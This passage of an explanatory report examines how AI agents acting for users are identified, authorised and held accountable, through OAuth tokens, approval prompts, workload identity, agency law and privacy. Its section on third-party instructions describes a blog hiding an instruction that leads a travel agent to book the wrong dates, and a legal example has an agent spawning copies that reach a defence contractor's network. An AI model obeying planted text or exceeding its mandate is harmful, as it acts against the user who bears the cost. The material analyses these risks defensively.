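If the agent used Alice's identity throughout, the fare server would either refuse the request or log her as having read confidential prices. If the agent used its own identity throughout, the airline wouldn't know whose account to use. Both logs need to include the same task identifier so that an investigator can easily tell that the two steps belong together.

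In Stevens's design, which mixes identities, the agent searches documents as the employee who asked, so a hostile instruction can't make it open files that the employee couldn't. The agent never holds a credential for the mail server. Salesforce separates the roles more strictly. Its Service Agents always run as a dedicated user, while its Employee Agents follow the permissions of the person who calls them, so a company that wants both has to build two agents.

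Separate tokens don't stop an agent from passing on what it has read. An agent that has read the negotiated fares as itself can still repeat them to Alice, just as it repeated the salaries to Ben.

### Long-lived grants

If Alice asks the agent at 18:00 to watch fares overnight, it can use a refresh token to renew its hour-long access token, and by 03:00 it has done so nine times without her involvement. In OpenID Connect, a client requests the offline_access permission so that it can keep working when the user isn't present. If the provider issues a new ID token during the night, OpenID Connect Core 1.0 (Sakimura et al.) requires any auth_time in it to show when Alice originally logged in, so she doesn't appear to have logged in at 03:00.

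South describes an agent that spends days or weeks setting up a new employee's equipment, accounts and benefits. The white paper argues that such an agent needs a lasting identity, separate from that of the person who started the task. A thief who stole its credentials could use them in several systems for weeks, so the company must be able to delete the agent's identity everywhere as well as cancel its current tokens.

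Another precaution is to limit how many times a credential can be used. Alice's credential could allow 200 searches and one booking. Even if the airline learned of a withdrawal an hour late, the agent could buy at most one more ticket. But someone has to count the uses, so the airline could no longer rely only on checking the token's signature and expiry time.

### Approval on Alice's phone

A refresh token extends a permission Alice has already given. If the agent needs a new permission while she is away, it can use Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), an OpenID standard by Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021). "Backchannel" means that the agent contacts the provider directly instead of through her browser. The standard's examples are a bank teller, a call centre and a payment terminal.

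Suppose that at 21:40, while Alice is at dinner, the agent finds a seat for €430, which is above her €400 limit:

1. The agent authenticates itself to Alice's provider and sends a request.
2. The provider checks the request and replies with an identifier for it, a time limit and often a minimum interval between status checks.
3. The provider sends a prompt to Alice's phone. She authenticates, perhaps with a fingerprint, and approves or refuses.
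4. The agent learns the result. Depending on how its operator registered it, the agent asks the provider repeatedly, waits for a notice and then collects the tokens, or receives the tokens directly.
5. If Alice approved, the provider issues an ID token, an access token and possibly a refresh token.
6. The agent sends the access token to the airline and books the seat.

In simplified form, the request in step 1 and the provider's reply in step 2 might be:

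```
Request
  scope:             openid flights:book
  id_token_hint:     (Alice's earlier ID token)
  binding_message:   LIS 14 MAR EUR430
  requested_expiry:  600

Reply
  auth_req_id:       1c266114...
  expires_in:        600
  interval:          5
```

If Alice refuses, the agent receives the error access_denied. If she doesn't look at her phone for ten minutes, the request expires and the agent has to start again.

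The request must identify exactly one user. If company policy required Alice's manager to approve the fare, the agent would name the manager in the request, and the manager would be the subject of the resulting tokens. The airline would still need a way to connect the approval to Alice's account.

South suggests using the binding message to explain the action to the user. Fernandez and colleagues intended it mainly as a short code shown on two screens, so that the user can see that the prompt belongs to her transaction, but Alice is at dinner and has only one screen. The agent also writes the message, so a faulty agent could show her an April date and then use the token for a March booking, since flights:book covers both. If the agent signed its request and the provider kept the signed copy, the provider could later prove which date the agent had asked her to approve.

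Anyone who can send such requests can pester Alice with them. CIBA's optional defence is a secret user code, which the client must ask her for each time and must not store, so it doesn't work for an agent whose user is away. The standard suggests that providers not require the code from clients that have already established a secure connection with the user, as the travel agent might have done when Alice first logged in.

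### When people approve too much

The usual objection to approval prompts is that people will stop reading them. South imagines an advertising agent that makes hundreds of changes in seconds from a single instruction, and Otsuka and colleagues conclude that CIBA can't keep up with autonomous agents. An experiment by Yan (2026) supports them. People who had to approve every action spent about 8 seconds on each, so 300 approvals would take 40 minutes.

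Some users turn approval prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, for example showing a command but not its effect on the files. Because the reports cover only cases where something went wrong, they can't be used to estimate how often automatic approval causes damage.

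In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents, made over seven months by 400 repeat reviewers. Reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the latest tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. But the agents may have improved, which would justify approving more of their work. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality and don't claim to have proved habituation.

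Experience may also change how people supervise. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites measurements by Anthropic in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often. A user who stops reading prompts may still be watching the results, but that is little help when an action can't be undone, such as buying a non-refundable ticket.

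### Limits in advance and prompts for risky actions

South offers two main alternatives to approving every action. Alice could set limits in advance, or the system could approve routine actions automatically and send her a CIBA prompt only for unusual ones. Yan's experiment tested simple versions of both. The 113 participants, none from the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the task.

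| Method | Average prompts | Unrequested actions blocked | Unrequested actions approved when prompted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| A model decides when to ask | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Rules set in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

Participants who wrote rules did worst, mainly because they put off the decision. For each of four categories, such as spending money, they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When prompted, they then approved most of the unrequested actions. The higher approval rate may partly reflect who saw the prompts, since people who chose "never" blocked those actions without seeing a prompt, but that can't explain why the group blocked fewer actions overall.

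The model correctly prompted people for approval of all seven unrequested actions, but they approved almost half of them. At least in this test, fewer prompts were not enough to stop people from approving such actions.

The experiment is a limited guide to Alice's case. It took about 11 minutes and involved no real money, so it is weak evidence about fatigue over months. Yan also added participants to the rules group after the random assignment ended. Most importantly, the rules covered whole categories and had no amounts or dates. A rule that the agent may spend up to €400 on an economy fare settles far more decisions than "ask me before spending money".

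*AC4A* (2026) describes a system with narrower permissions. A user can grant access to a calendar for July 2026 only, and the system logs which permission allowed or blocked each attempt. The system could also suggest rules based on the user's past decisions. However, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, because people may approve out of habit or a need to keep working.

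A party other than the agent also needs to enforce any limit. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that approaches vary widely and that some systems rely on the agent's best efforts to comply. For Alice, the airline or the authorization server should enforce the limits, with a CIBA prompt for anything outside them. The limits should include the April conference dates as well as the price, because a system that checked only the fare could approve a €180 economy seat to Lisbon on 14 March.

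## What a verified assertion proves about who acted

Suppose the agent bought that €180 seat to Lisbon on 14 March, and in May Alice asks her bank to reverse the payment. The airline has kept the access token from the booking. The token carries the signature of Alice's provider, had not expired at 9:25, and lists Alice as the subject and travel-agent.example as the actor. Alice owes the airline €180 only if the provider issued the token, the travel agent's software sent the request, Alice wanted this flight or is at least bound by it, and the law makes her bear the loss. A valid token is good evidence for some of these conditions but almost no evidence for the others.

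### Whether the provider issued the token

A valid signature shows that somebody used the provider's private key. That is nearly always the provider itself. But in May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and links to China used a Microsoft signing key to forge tokens and read other people's email. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, reported in 2024 that the group had entered the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

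The attack needed two failures. The group had obtained a key from 2016 that Microsoft used for consumer accounts and should already have retired. Microsoft's email service then accepted tokens signed with that key for government and company accounts, when it should have rejected them. Microsoft later explained that the email developers had wrongly assumed that a shared software library checked whether a key was valid for the type of account. According to the board, Microsoft did not know how or when the group obtained the key.

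Whoever holds a provider's current signing key can put any name in the subject field and the actor claim. A forger could therefore attribute an action to a travel agent that never ran, and the token would pass all the airline's checks. The provider's log of issued tokens would have no entry for the forged token, which is one reason to ask for that log. The 2023 attack was also discovered through logs, when the State Department noticed unusual access in detailed mailbox records that Microsoft charged extra for at the time.

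In September, NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting tokens from attackers. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) describes recommendations to agencies and cloud providers on issuing, verifying and revoking tokens. A stolen provider key is an unlikely explanation for a €180 ticket, because anyone who had one would use it for something more valuable.

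### Whether the named agent was running

The provider put travel-agent.example in the actor claim because some program authenticated under that name. If the program used an API key, the provider learned only that the program had a copy of the key. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), the IETF draft also known as AI-Auth, calls such keys an "antipattern" for agents. It recommends workload identity instead, which identifies a running program using evidence from the environment it runs in.

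The most widely used system of this kind is SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone. A SPIFFE name looks like a web address, for example spiffe://travel-agent.example/booking. The IETF's WIMSE group is standardising a more general version. With SPIRE, the main software for SPIFFE, the travel agent would get its credential roughly like this:

1. The operator writes a rule in advance. It might give the name above to any program that runs from a certain file, under a certain user account, on the operator's own machines.
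2. The machine proves its own identity to the operator's identity server, perhaps with a security chip or a signed document from the cloud company.
3. The agent's program starts and asks a small service on the same machine for a credential. It doesn't need a password for this.
4. The service asks the operating system which program is making the request and compares the answer with the rule.
5. If they match, the program receives a short-lived credential that ties the name to a cryptographic key. It has to renew the credential before it expires.

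The agent can then present the credential to Alice's provider as its actor token.

Kasselman and colleagues call the check before issuance "posture assessment". The evidence can include measurements by secure hardware, the origin of the software, its configuration, or the operator's assertions. The draft doesn't require any particular kind, and a single signal may be enough when the risk is low, so two credentials in the same format can rest on very different evidence. Unless the issuer includes that evidence, which is optional, the airline can't tell whether a security chip measured the software or the operator only vouched for it.

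The rule in step 1 describes a kind of program, so every copy that fits it gets the same name. An operator with 3,000 copies of the travel agent may well want this, because any copy can then take over another's work. Kasselman and colleagues require each agent to have exactly one identifier, but an operator can meet this requirement by treating all 3,000 copies as one agent. Otsuka and colleagues describe workload identity as a way to distinguish thousands of simultaneous copies, but this works only if the operator gives each copy its own name or records which copy held which key. Otherwise the credential shows only that one of the 3,000 copies acted. Otsuka and colleagues also point out that anybody can clone software, so nothing ensures that a copy is unique unless its identity is tied to particular hardware.

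Workload identity can still stop the operator from denying that its software asked for 14 March, which a DPoP proof can't do. The WIMSE profile for signed requests requires the program to sign a hash of the request's contents, which would include the date. The WIMSE group has adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with a working group version, but the new version is also a draft, and an airline can't yet expect agents to follow it.

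### Proving which code ran

Even a signature made with a hardware-protected key shows only that the program could use the key. Someone who took over the operator's server could run different code and still sign requests. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes making the code itself the agent's identity and tying that identity to a particular user.

Their system depends on a zero-knowledge virtual machine. This runs a program and produces a mathematical proof that a program with a certain hash, and no other, produced a certain output. The proof doesn't reveal the private data that went into the calculation. For Alice's agent, the procedure would be:

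1. Alice stores a numerical template of her face in the agent's configuration. She registers herself and the agent on a blockchain, a public record that nobody can quietly alter, with hashes of the agent's code and configuration.
2. When she starts a task, the agent compares a new picture of her with the template and proves that the two are similar enough.
3. The agent proves that its configuration matches the registered hash.
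4. After each turn, meaning one reply from the language model and the action that follows, the agent proves that the registered code handled the reply. It also proves that the reply came from the stated server. Each proof includes a check of the one before it, so nobody can drop or reorder the steps.
5. The airline checks the last proof, along with a credential signed with Alice's key that sets out the agent's permissions.

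Lin and colleagues built a prototype and measured it on an ordinary computer with an Apple M1 chip:

| Step | Time to make the proof | Time to check it | Size of the proof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Face comparison | 15.0 s | 14 ms | 238 KB |
| Configuration | 31.4 s | 28 ms | 488 KB |
| Turn 1 | 40.1 s | 43 ms | 737 KB |
| Turn 2 | 37.7 s | 74 ms | 987 KB |
| Turn 3 | 38.3 s | 93 ms | 1,236 KB |

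The airline has little work to do, but the agent needs about 162 seconds to generate the proof for a task with three turns, even though the underlying calculations take less than a tenth of a second. At the same rate, a booking that took 20 turns would need almost 14 minutes and produce a proof of about 5.5 MB. Faster hardware would help, and 14 minutes may be tolerable for a house purchase, but a cheap seat could sell out in that time. Users also have to pay for registration. On the Ethereum blockchain, registering a user took about 390,000 units of "gas", the measure by which users pay for computation, and registering an agent took 508,000. The owner has to update the record whenever the agent's code changes, because each new version has a new hash.

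The face comparison seems to be the weakest part. The proof shows only that the stored template is similar to a second set of numbers, which is supposed to come from the camera. Someone who controlled the computer and had the template could use it for both, unless the camera signed its pictures. The proof also doesn't cover the language model, which runs on another company's server. The airline could verify that a reply came from that server and that the registered code acted on it, but not that the model had read the calendar correctly.

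### Instructions from third parties

Prompt injection can make even a correctly identified agent running the registered code follow a stranger's instructions. Suppose the travel agent reads travel blogs while it looks for flights. The owner of one blog earns a commission on March fares and has hidden an instruction on the page for AI assistants to choose the March dates. The language model receives Alice's request, the operator's standing instructions and the text of the page as one sequence. It has no fully reliable way to distinguish the instructions it should follow from other text, so it may treat the hidden line as part of its task.

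The agent then books 14 March with its own key and valid token. No credential has leaked, and every check described so far would succeed. The blog's owner is most at fault, but their name appears in none of the tokens.

Kasselman and colleagues forbid giving the language model access to an agent's credentials, so that hostile text can't trick the model into revealing them. The rule is sensible, but it would not have stopped the booking, because the model only has to choose the action and the program around it attaches the credential. A limit on the travel dates, enforced by the airline, would have stopped the booking regardless of the text on the blog.

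Prompt injection makes it clear that the token shows what the agent was allowed to do, not what Alice intended. The agent had permission to book flights for her, but she may have wanted a different flight or not thought about dates at all.

### Signed records of what the user wanted

The obvious remedy is to have Alice sign her instruction. South and colleagues' delegation token has the user sign permissions, and Lin and colleagues' credential adds a definition of the task. But the agent's software writes that definition, then checks Alice's face and signs with her key. The published procedure has no step in which she reads what she is signing.

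Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, handles this more carefully. When Alice is present, she signs a "cart mandate" that contains the exact purchase and its price. When she is away, the agent relies on an "intent mandate" she signed earlier, which describes what she wants and sets limits such as an expiry time. In the first version of the protocol, the shopping agent writes the description and the user confirms it. This is better than a definition Alice never reads, but only if she notices the expiry time when she confirms.

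It might seem safer to sign her exact words. Compare what the two kinds of record could contain:

| | Text | Use to the airline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alice's own message | "I need to get to the Lisbon conference, cheap please" | Faithful, but contains no date to enforce |
| The agent's version | Economy, Lisbon, 14 March, up to €400 | Enforceable, but may be wrong |

Her message is good evidence of what she asked for, but it is nearly useless as a rule, so the agent translates it into one. The signature on the agent's version proves that she approved it, but the mistake may have happened in the translation. Kasselman and colleagues, who call the user's task a "mission", leave that translation outside the scope of their draft. An investigator would want both texts, ideally signed together, to see where they differ.

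NIST has asked how agents could record their "actions and intent" in a log that nobody can tamper with. This is much easier for actions than for intent, because an agent's log of its intent is presumably text that the model generates about itself. Even if nobody tampers with that text, it may not match whatever led to the booking.

### Thin and thick identity

Flanagan suggests that liability may be the most compelling reason to identify agents, and asks who is responsible if an AI travel agent exceeds its budget or buys something its user told it not to. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that the law needs two kinds of identity to answer such questions. Thin identity connects each AI action to a human principal. They compare it to the rules that require banks to identify their customers. Thick identity distinguishes AI agents from one another as lasting units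 with stable and coherent goals.

Their example shows why the second is hard. A user lets an AI agent fix a slow internet connection. The agent creates seventeen copies of itself, which bring in models from other companies and consult an outside mapping service. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Something that identified itself as one version of the agent had approved the connection, but no company recognises that version, and some of the other agents no longer exist. Arbel and colleagues ask how many AI actors this story involves, and several answers are defensible.

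Alice's token works fairly well for thin identity because it identifies her account and, through the domain in the actor claim, the operator. However, Arbel and colleagues want to link the AI's actions to the humans most able to control it. For a faulty calendar tool, those are the operator's staff, not Alice. The token works poorly for thick identity, and numbering the copies wouldn't fix this. Two copies with the same goal might sensibly count as one actor, and a single copy might start pursuing a different goal after an update.

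Whether the law needs thick identity is disputed. Arbel and colleagues quote the legal scholar Jack Balkin, who sees the key question as how to divide rights and duties among human beings. They reply that agents increasingly make decisions that no human reviews, so penalties for humans will sometimes fail to prevent harm, and the law will have to give the AIs themselves a reason to behave. Thick identity may therefore become important for agents that run for months and control money, because a penalty that falls on the wrong AI would deter nothing. For one wrong ticket, thin identity seems enough, because the airline wants €180 from a person or a company and doesn't need to deter the AI agent.

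Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. An action would legally count as the company's only if it carried the company's digital certificate, and the AI in charge could pass limited permissions to other AIs. The law would require identifiable human owners, which provides thin identity. For thick identity, they rely on incentives. An AI that needs the company's money and computing power would share control only with AIs that have the same goals, and companies that chose the wrong AIs would eventually go broke.

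If Alice's travel agent were an A-corp, the airline could claim against it without finding out which copy made the mistake. The certificate would help settle who pays but not what went wrong, because an AI manager misled by a travel blog would still present a valid certificate. The proposal also needs new laws, since Arbel and colleagues expect that voluntary adoption would not be enough.

### What agency law adds

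The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, not as an agent in the legal sense. Courts would therefore have to apply by analogy the long-established rules for people who act for others, but those rules separate two issues that a token combines.

Actual authority depends on what the agent could reasonably believe its principal wanted. If Alice had asked for a flight in the week of an April conference, a human assistant who booked one in March would have had no actual authority to do so. Apparent authority depends on what the other side could reasonably believe because of something the principal had said or done. If Alice approved the travel agent on a consent screen for flight bookings, the airline had good reason to think the agent could buy her a ticket, and she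 might be bound by the purchase even though it was a mistake. The token is useful evidence of apparent authority if it was issued because Alice herself approved the agent. If the operator registered the agent without involving her, or her employer's administrator approved it for all staff, the airline would have to try to bind the employer instead or rely on something else Alice had said or done.

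Even if the ticket binds Alice, she could pay the airline and then claim the money from the operator, depending on their contract and on consumer law. The operator probably couldn't avoid liability by blaming its software. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate Jake Moffatt, whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The case concerned a company's own chatbot and a small sum, so it is weak evidence of how courts will treat an agent that buys from a third party. Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that no jurisdiction had established a liability framework for autonomous agents. The EU's AI Act, for example, classifies risks but doesn't assign responsibility when an agent exceeds its mandate.

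### NIST's work on agent identity

In its February concept paper, NIST asks how to ensure non-repudiation for an agent's actions and how to tie them back to a human's authorization. It also asks how to prevent prompt injection and limit the damage afterwards, and it proposes tracking where prompts and other inputs came from. In disputes like Alice's, that tracking would help to show whether March came from her or from a blog. NIST plans to produce a practice guide with working examples built from commercial products.

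However, the project's initial scope covers only agents inside organisations that control both the agent and the systems it uses, which leaves out Alice's case. NIST says it could address public-facing and individual agents later. This is a reasonable place to start, but a company investigating its own agent can usually get all the logs, whereas the airline has to ask someone it doesn't know for them.

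NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from 27 August, explains that the consumer case is harder because a business has little or no control over the identity of a customer's agent. NIST wants agents to have their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the identity of whoever operates them, and says non-repudiation is a core requirement for financial transactions. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is in the early stages of exploring agent credentials tied to a user's identity. NIST expects people to keep sharing passwords until the secure method is also easy.

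The post also warns that approval prompts can weaken the evidence they are supposed to create. If Alice approves requests by reflex, the record of her approval is weak evidence of what she accepted. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series on 27 October.

### The records an investigator needs

In comments to NIST, two industry coalitions asked for records that let organisations reconstruct events and assign responsibility. Kotz, in *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, lists durable logs, clear attribution, and a clear distinction between what the human intended and what the agent did. For the Lisbon booking, an investigator would need roughly the following:

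| What is in doubt | Record | Who has it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether the provider issued the token | The log of issued tokens, an archived copy of the public key | The provider, an independent archive |
| Whether the operator's software asked for 14 March | The booking request with a signature over its contents | The airline |
| Which software ran | The copy's identifier, the versions of its model, tools and instructions, and the evidence checked before it got its credential | The operator |
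| What Alice asked for | Her original message | The operator |
| What Alice approved | The consent screen or prompt exactly as she saw it | The provider |
| What else influenced the agent | The web pages and tool results it read, with times | The operator |
| Who bears the loss | The terms that Alice accepted from the airline and the operator | All three |

The operator has to save the model's output when it is produced, because a model can answer the same request differently each time. Rerunning the agent in May may produce a correct April booking, but that would not show what the model produced in February.

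The log also has to preserve identities as they were at the time of the action. *SoulAuth* (KunYuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) warns that if a record of a past event depends on an editable profile, a later edit can change who seems to have acted. If the airline's log contained only a link to its current entry for the travel agent, and another company bought the product in April, the log would attribute a February booking to the new owner. The paper reports that its identity system for people and long-running AI agents, also called SoulAuth, doesn't yet fully meet this requirement.

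Most of the useful records belong to the operator, who may be the party at fault. The operator could make later changes detectable by sending a hash of each day's log to an independent service, which would store it with the date. The operator could still leave something out that day, but it would have to do so before it knew Alice would complain. If the saved pages include the blog's hidden line, the operator has a claim against the blog's owner but must also explain why its agent obeyed the line. If Alice asked for March in her own message, the airline can probably keep the €180.

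## What attribution reveals about users

The records that would settle the dispute over Alice's ticket also describe Alice, and an agent that makes no mistakes produces the same records.

### What each party learns

To plan the trip, the agent might use ten services: three airlines, four hotels, a railway, an insurer and the conference's registration site. Alice could instead log in to all ten herself. In the comparison below, the agent uses token exchange and Alice's OpenID provider also runs the authorization server.

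| Party | Alice logs in ten times | The agent visits for her |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Provider, at login | All ten websites, and when she logged in to each | That she uses the travel agent |
| Provider, at token exchange | Nothing | All ten services, and the permissions the agent wants at each |
| Provider, at introspection | Nothing | When the agent uses each service, and how often |
| Each service | What Alice does there | The same, plus which agent she uses and perhaps her limits |
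| Agent's operator | Nothing | Her request, all ten visits and every result |

Either way, the provider learns which services Alice's agent visits. *RFC 8707* (Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig) defines how a client tells the authorization server which service it wants a token for. The server uses this to restrict the token's audience, which stops a dishonest hotel from reusing Alice's token at an airline but also shows the provider each service the agent plans to use. A single token for all ten services, bound to the agent's key to prevent reuse, would hide which of them the agent visited. But each service would then receive the same token, and they could use it to match their records.

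Introspection, in which a service asks the provider whether a token is still valid, gives the provider a much more detailed record of Alice's activity. If ten services each query the provider and save each reply for 30 seconds, the provider could collect up to 120 timestamps an hour from each service, or 1,200 in all, whereas ten ordinary logins would give it ten. Verifying tokens locally avoids this, but the services then find out later that Alice has withdrawn her permission. If an airline runs its own authorization server, that server gets the queries, and Alice's provider knows only that it issued a grant.

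The biggest change is that the agent's operator sees what Alice does at all ten sites, which no party to an ordinary login does. Running both the agent and its language model on her own computer would help with this, but hiding her name from the airlines would not.

Alice may also not realise how much she has agreed to. The OpenID Foundation considers access a greater privacy risk when the user is absent than when she is present, and warns that clicking "accept" may not be valid consent if she didn't understand the consequences.

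### What the agent's instructions reveal

In December 2026, Flanagan argued that an agent's requests can reveal its user's goals and constraints, and which decisions she is willing to hand over. A record that somebody looked at several airline websites reveals less than a record that she asked for a flight that suits her medical condition, stays within her budget and gets her to a job interview her employer doesn't know about.

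Flanagan worries that services will exchange so much information to establish trust in an agent that somebody can connect a user's activities across different parts of their life. Much of this information may be unnecessary, because a service can verify that an agent has permission to do something without knowing who gave the permission. Flanagan doesn't object to telling a service that its visitor is an agent, since that needn't identify the user.

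An airline that can enforce Alice's €400 limit, for example, also knows the most she will pay, and could offer her the €180 seat for €390. The authorization server could instead compare the fare with the limit and issue a token for one booking at €180. The airline would never see the limit, but the provider would learn the fare.

Nagabhushanaradhya, whose OIDC-A tokens can include the purpose of a delegation, recommends including only what a service needs to decide whether to authorize a request. An airline, for example, doesn't need to know why Alice is going to Lisbon. Nagabhushanaradhya also warns that delegation chains can expose how an organisation works. If Alice's employer used one agent for travel and another for legal advice on a merger, a hotel that received a chain containing both could learn about the merger.

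### Pairwise identifiers

If the provider gives every website the same identifier for Alice, such as 70451982, an airline and a hotel can match their records about her. OpenID Connect therefore also allows pairwise identifiers, which differ from one website to the next. One method that the OpenID Foundation suggests is a hash:

sub = SHA-256(website's host ‖ Alice's account number ‖ salt)

The sign ‖ means joining texts end to end, and the salt is a value that only the provider knows. The results, shortened, might be:

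| Text before hashing | Alice's identifier |
| --- | --- |
| airline.example ‖ 70451982 ‖ salt | 5d0c... |
| hotel.example ‖ 70451982 ‖ salt | b71e... |

The airline receives 5d0c... every time, so it can still find Alice's account. If the hash didn't include a secret salt, the airline or the hotel could hash all 100 million eight-digit account numbers until one matched.

This works less well for agents because the provider calculates the identifier for the client. When Alice signs in to the travel agent, the agent is the client, so she gets one identifier for everything it does. If the agent's access tokens contain that identifier, all ten services receive it.

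The IETF's *RFC 9068*, which defines a common format for signed access tokens, requires a subject identifier in every token. It tells the issuer to use a different identifier for each service to prevent tracking across services. To stop a single service from linking requests, the issuer would have to put a new identifier in every token. The agent would then need a new token for every request, so the issuer would know the time of each request.

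*OpenID Connect Ephemeral Subject Identifier 1.0* (Sakimura and Jay, 2026) defines a login identifier that changes at each visit. The specification became final in October. Such an identifier would suit a fare search but not a booking, because for a booking the airline has to find Alice's account.

A stable identifier for the agent can undo all of this:

```
Airline   user=5d0c...   agent=agent-8842   LIS 14 March
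Hotel     user=b71e...   agent=agent-8842   LIS 14-17 March
```

The two companies see different user identifiers for Alice, but if agent-8842 works only for her, they can use the agent's identifier to match her records just as easily as before. An agent identifier that a million customers share reveals far less, although the dates in Lisbon might narrow down which customer it was.

While the IETF was drafting its token format, a contributor to the mailing-list thread *Why does the "sub" need to be required?* similarly objected that a mandatory client ID would let services link all visits by the same client, and wanted both the client ID and the subject to be optional. The published standard requires both. Client IDs were usually specific to one authorization server at the time, but newer ones that are web addresses can be the same everywhere.

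Tracing a faulty agent across companies still requires a way to match its records. The provider could give the agent a pairwise identifier too and match the identifiers only during an investigation. The airline would then see what *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) calls a "partial identity" of the agent, and the provider would hold its "total identity", the collection of all its partial identities. The agent would also need a separate key for each service, because a public key that it uses everywhere is itself a stable identifier.

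The airline on this trip needs the name in Alice's passport and the hotel will probably ask for it too, so they can match her by name even if pairwise identifiers give each of them a different ID for her. The identifiers mainly protect her searches and her use of services that never ask who she is.

### Credentials that Alice holds

Pairwise identifiers don't hide anything from the provider. OpenID Connect lets Alice run a provider on her own phone so that no company logs her visits, but her own key then signs the ID token. The token therefore shows only that the same key-holder has returned, and an insurer that wants to know whether she is an adult needs confirmation from someone else.

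A verifiable credential supplies that without involving the issuer in every visit:

1. **Issue.** A government office checks Alice's documents and signs a credential with her name, her date of birth, a field saying that she is over 18, and a public key.
2. **Holding.** Alice stores the credential and the matching private key in a wallet app.
3. **Presentation.** The insurer asks whether she is over 18 and sends a nonce. The wallet reveals that field alone and signs the nonce.
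4. **Check.** The insurer checks the office's signature with the office's public key, and the signed nonce with Alice's.

Revealing one field without the others is called selective disclosure. In a common method, the office signs a list of hashes instead of the fields themselves:

*h* = H(salt, field name, value)

Each field has its own random salt. To reveal that she is over 18, Alice sends that field and its salt. The insurer computes the hash and finds it in the signed list. The salts prevent the insurer from working out her date of birth from the other hashes. Without them, it could easily hash every date in a century, about 36,500 in all, and look for a match.

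South and colleagues think selective disclosure can reduce both central logging and the matching of records across platforms. The second benefit is less certain, because the method above gives every service the same signature and public key for Alice, which they can use to match her records. To prevent this, she would need a supply of single-use credentials or a more advanced scheme that proves she has a valid signature without showing it. The issuer can also learn about her visits if services ask it whether her credential is still valid. It can avoid this by publishing a list of withdrawn credentials that anyone can download.

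An agent can also hold credentials, for example to prove that it passed a safety test without revealing its operator's instructions. But South and colleagues don't recommend replacing OpenID Connect with a system based only on credentials. OpenID Connect software already handles token renewal, withdrawal and audience restriction, and the new system would have to rebuild these functions at scale. They add that each check might need a new signature verification or a blockchain lookup, and that many companies would rather add credentials to their existing logins than replace them.

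They therefore favour a hybrid in which the agent's ID token might contain a verifiable credential with details about the agent. A service that can't read the credential can still use the rest of the token.

Most of these drawbacks are real, but having to verify signatures is a weak objection, since an airline already does so for every signed token. The hybrid also gives up much of the privacy, because the provider still learns about each visit if the agent needs a new token from it for each service. Alice would gain more if the agent used the provider for bookings and presented credentials directly to services that needed only one fact.

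### Proving only that a person exists

A credential could disclose only that a real person is responsible for the agent. South and colleagues suggest that online spaces meant for people could use such credentials to admit agents that act for verified humans. Without them, an age check that requires a face scan might lock out every agent, including those working for adults.

The bare fact doesn't stop one person from opening 10,000 accounts. For that, Alice's wallet could also compute a number for each service:

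*n* = H(Alice's secret, airline.example)

The wallet would prove that the secret belongs to a valid credential, without revealing the secret. All of Alice's agents would then share one number at the airline and another at the hotel. The airline could limit each person to two unpaid seats at a time without learning who anyone was.

*Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that proof-of-personhood systems were designed to guarantee one account per person, and argues that for agents, uniqueness would have to depend on the model, operator and declared capabilities. That matters if the airline wants to count agents, but to limit seat-holding it only has to count people. The number doesn't help the airline recover €180, however, because the airline can't trace it to a person.

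### An intermediary that holds the name

The trusted intermediary that Chan and colleagues propose wouldn't always have to reveal Alice's name. The airline could instead ask the intermediary to use her name appropriately, such as by forwarding her a bill, which may often be enough. Chan and colleagues compare the intermediary to internet service providers, which can share customer information in response to a criminal investigation.

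OpenID identity assertions don't settle who may ask for a user's identity, or on what grounds. If an unpaid bill is enough, anyone who wants to find Alice can invent one. But if the airline needs a court order to learn who owes it €180, it will probably write off the debt.

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, describe a national system in China that splits the intermediary in two. They helped to build and run it, and wrote before its public launch, planned for the third quarter of 2026, so they report no results from its use. If Alice lived in China, it would work like this:

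1. She verifies her identity, including a face check, with a service of the Ministry of Public Security.
2. The ministry gives another government body, the State Information Center, a reference number for her but not her name.
3. The center links the number to her agent's public key and issues a credential showing that a verified person is behind the agent.
4. The agent presents proof of this to the airline, which keeps a record.
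5. In a legal case, an authority compels the center to hand over the number, and then compels the ministry to match it to Alice.

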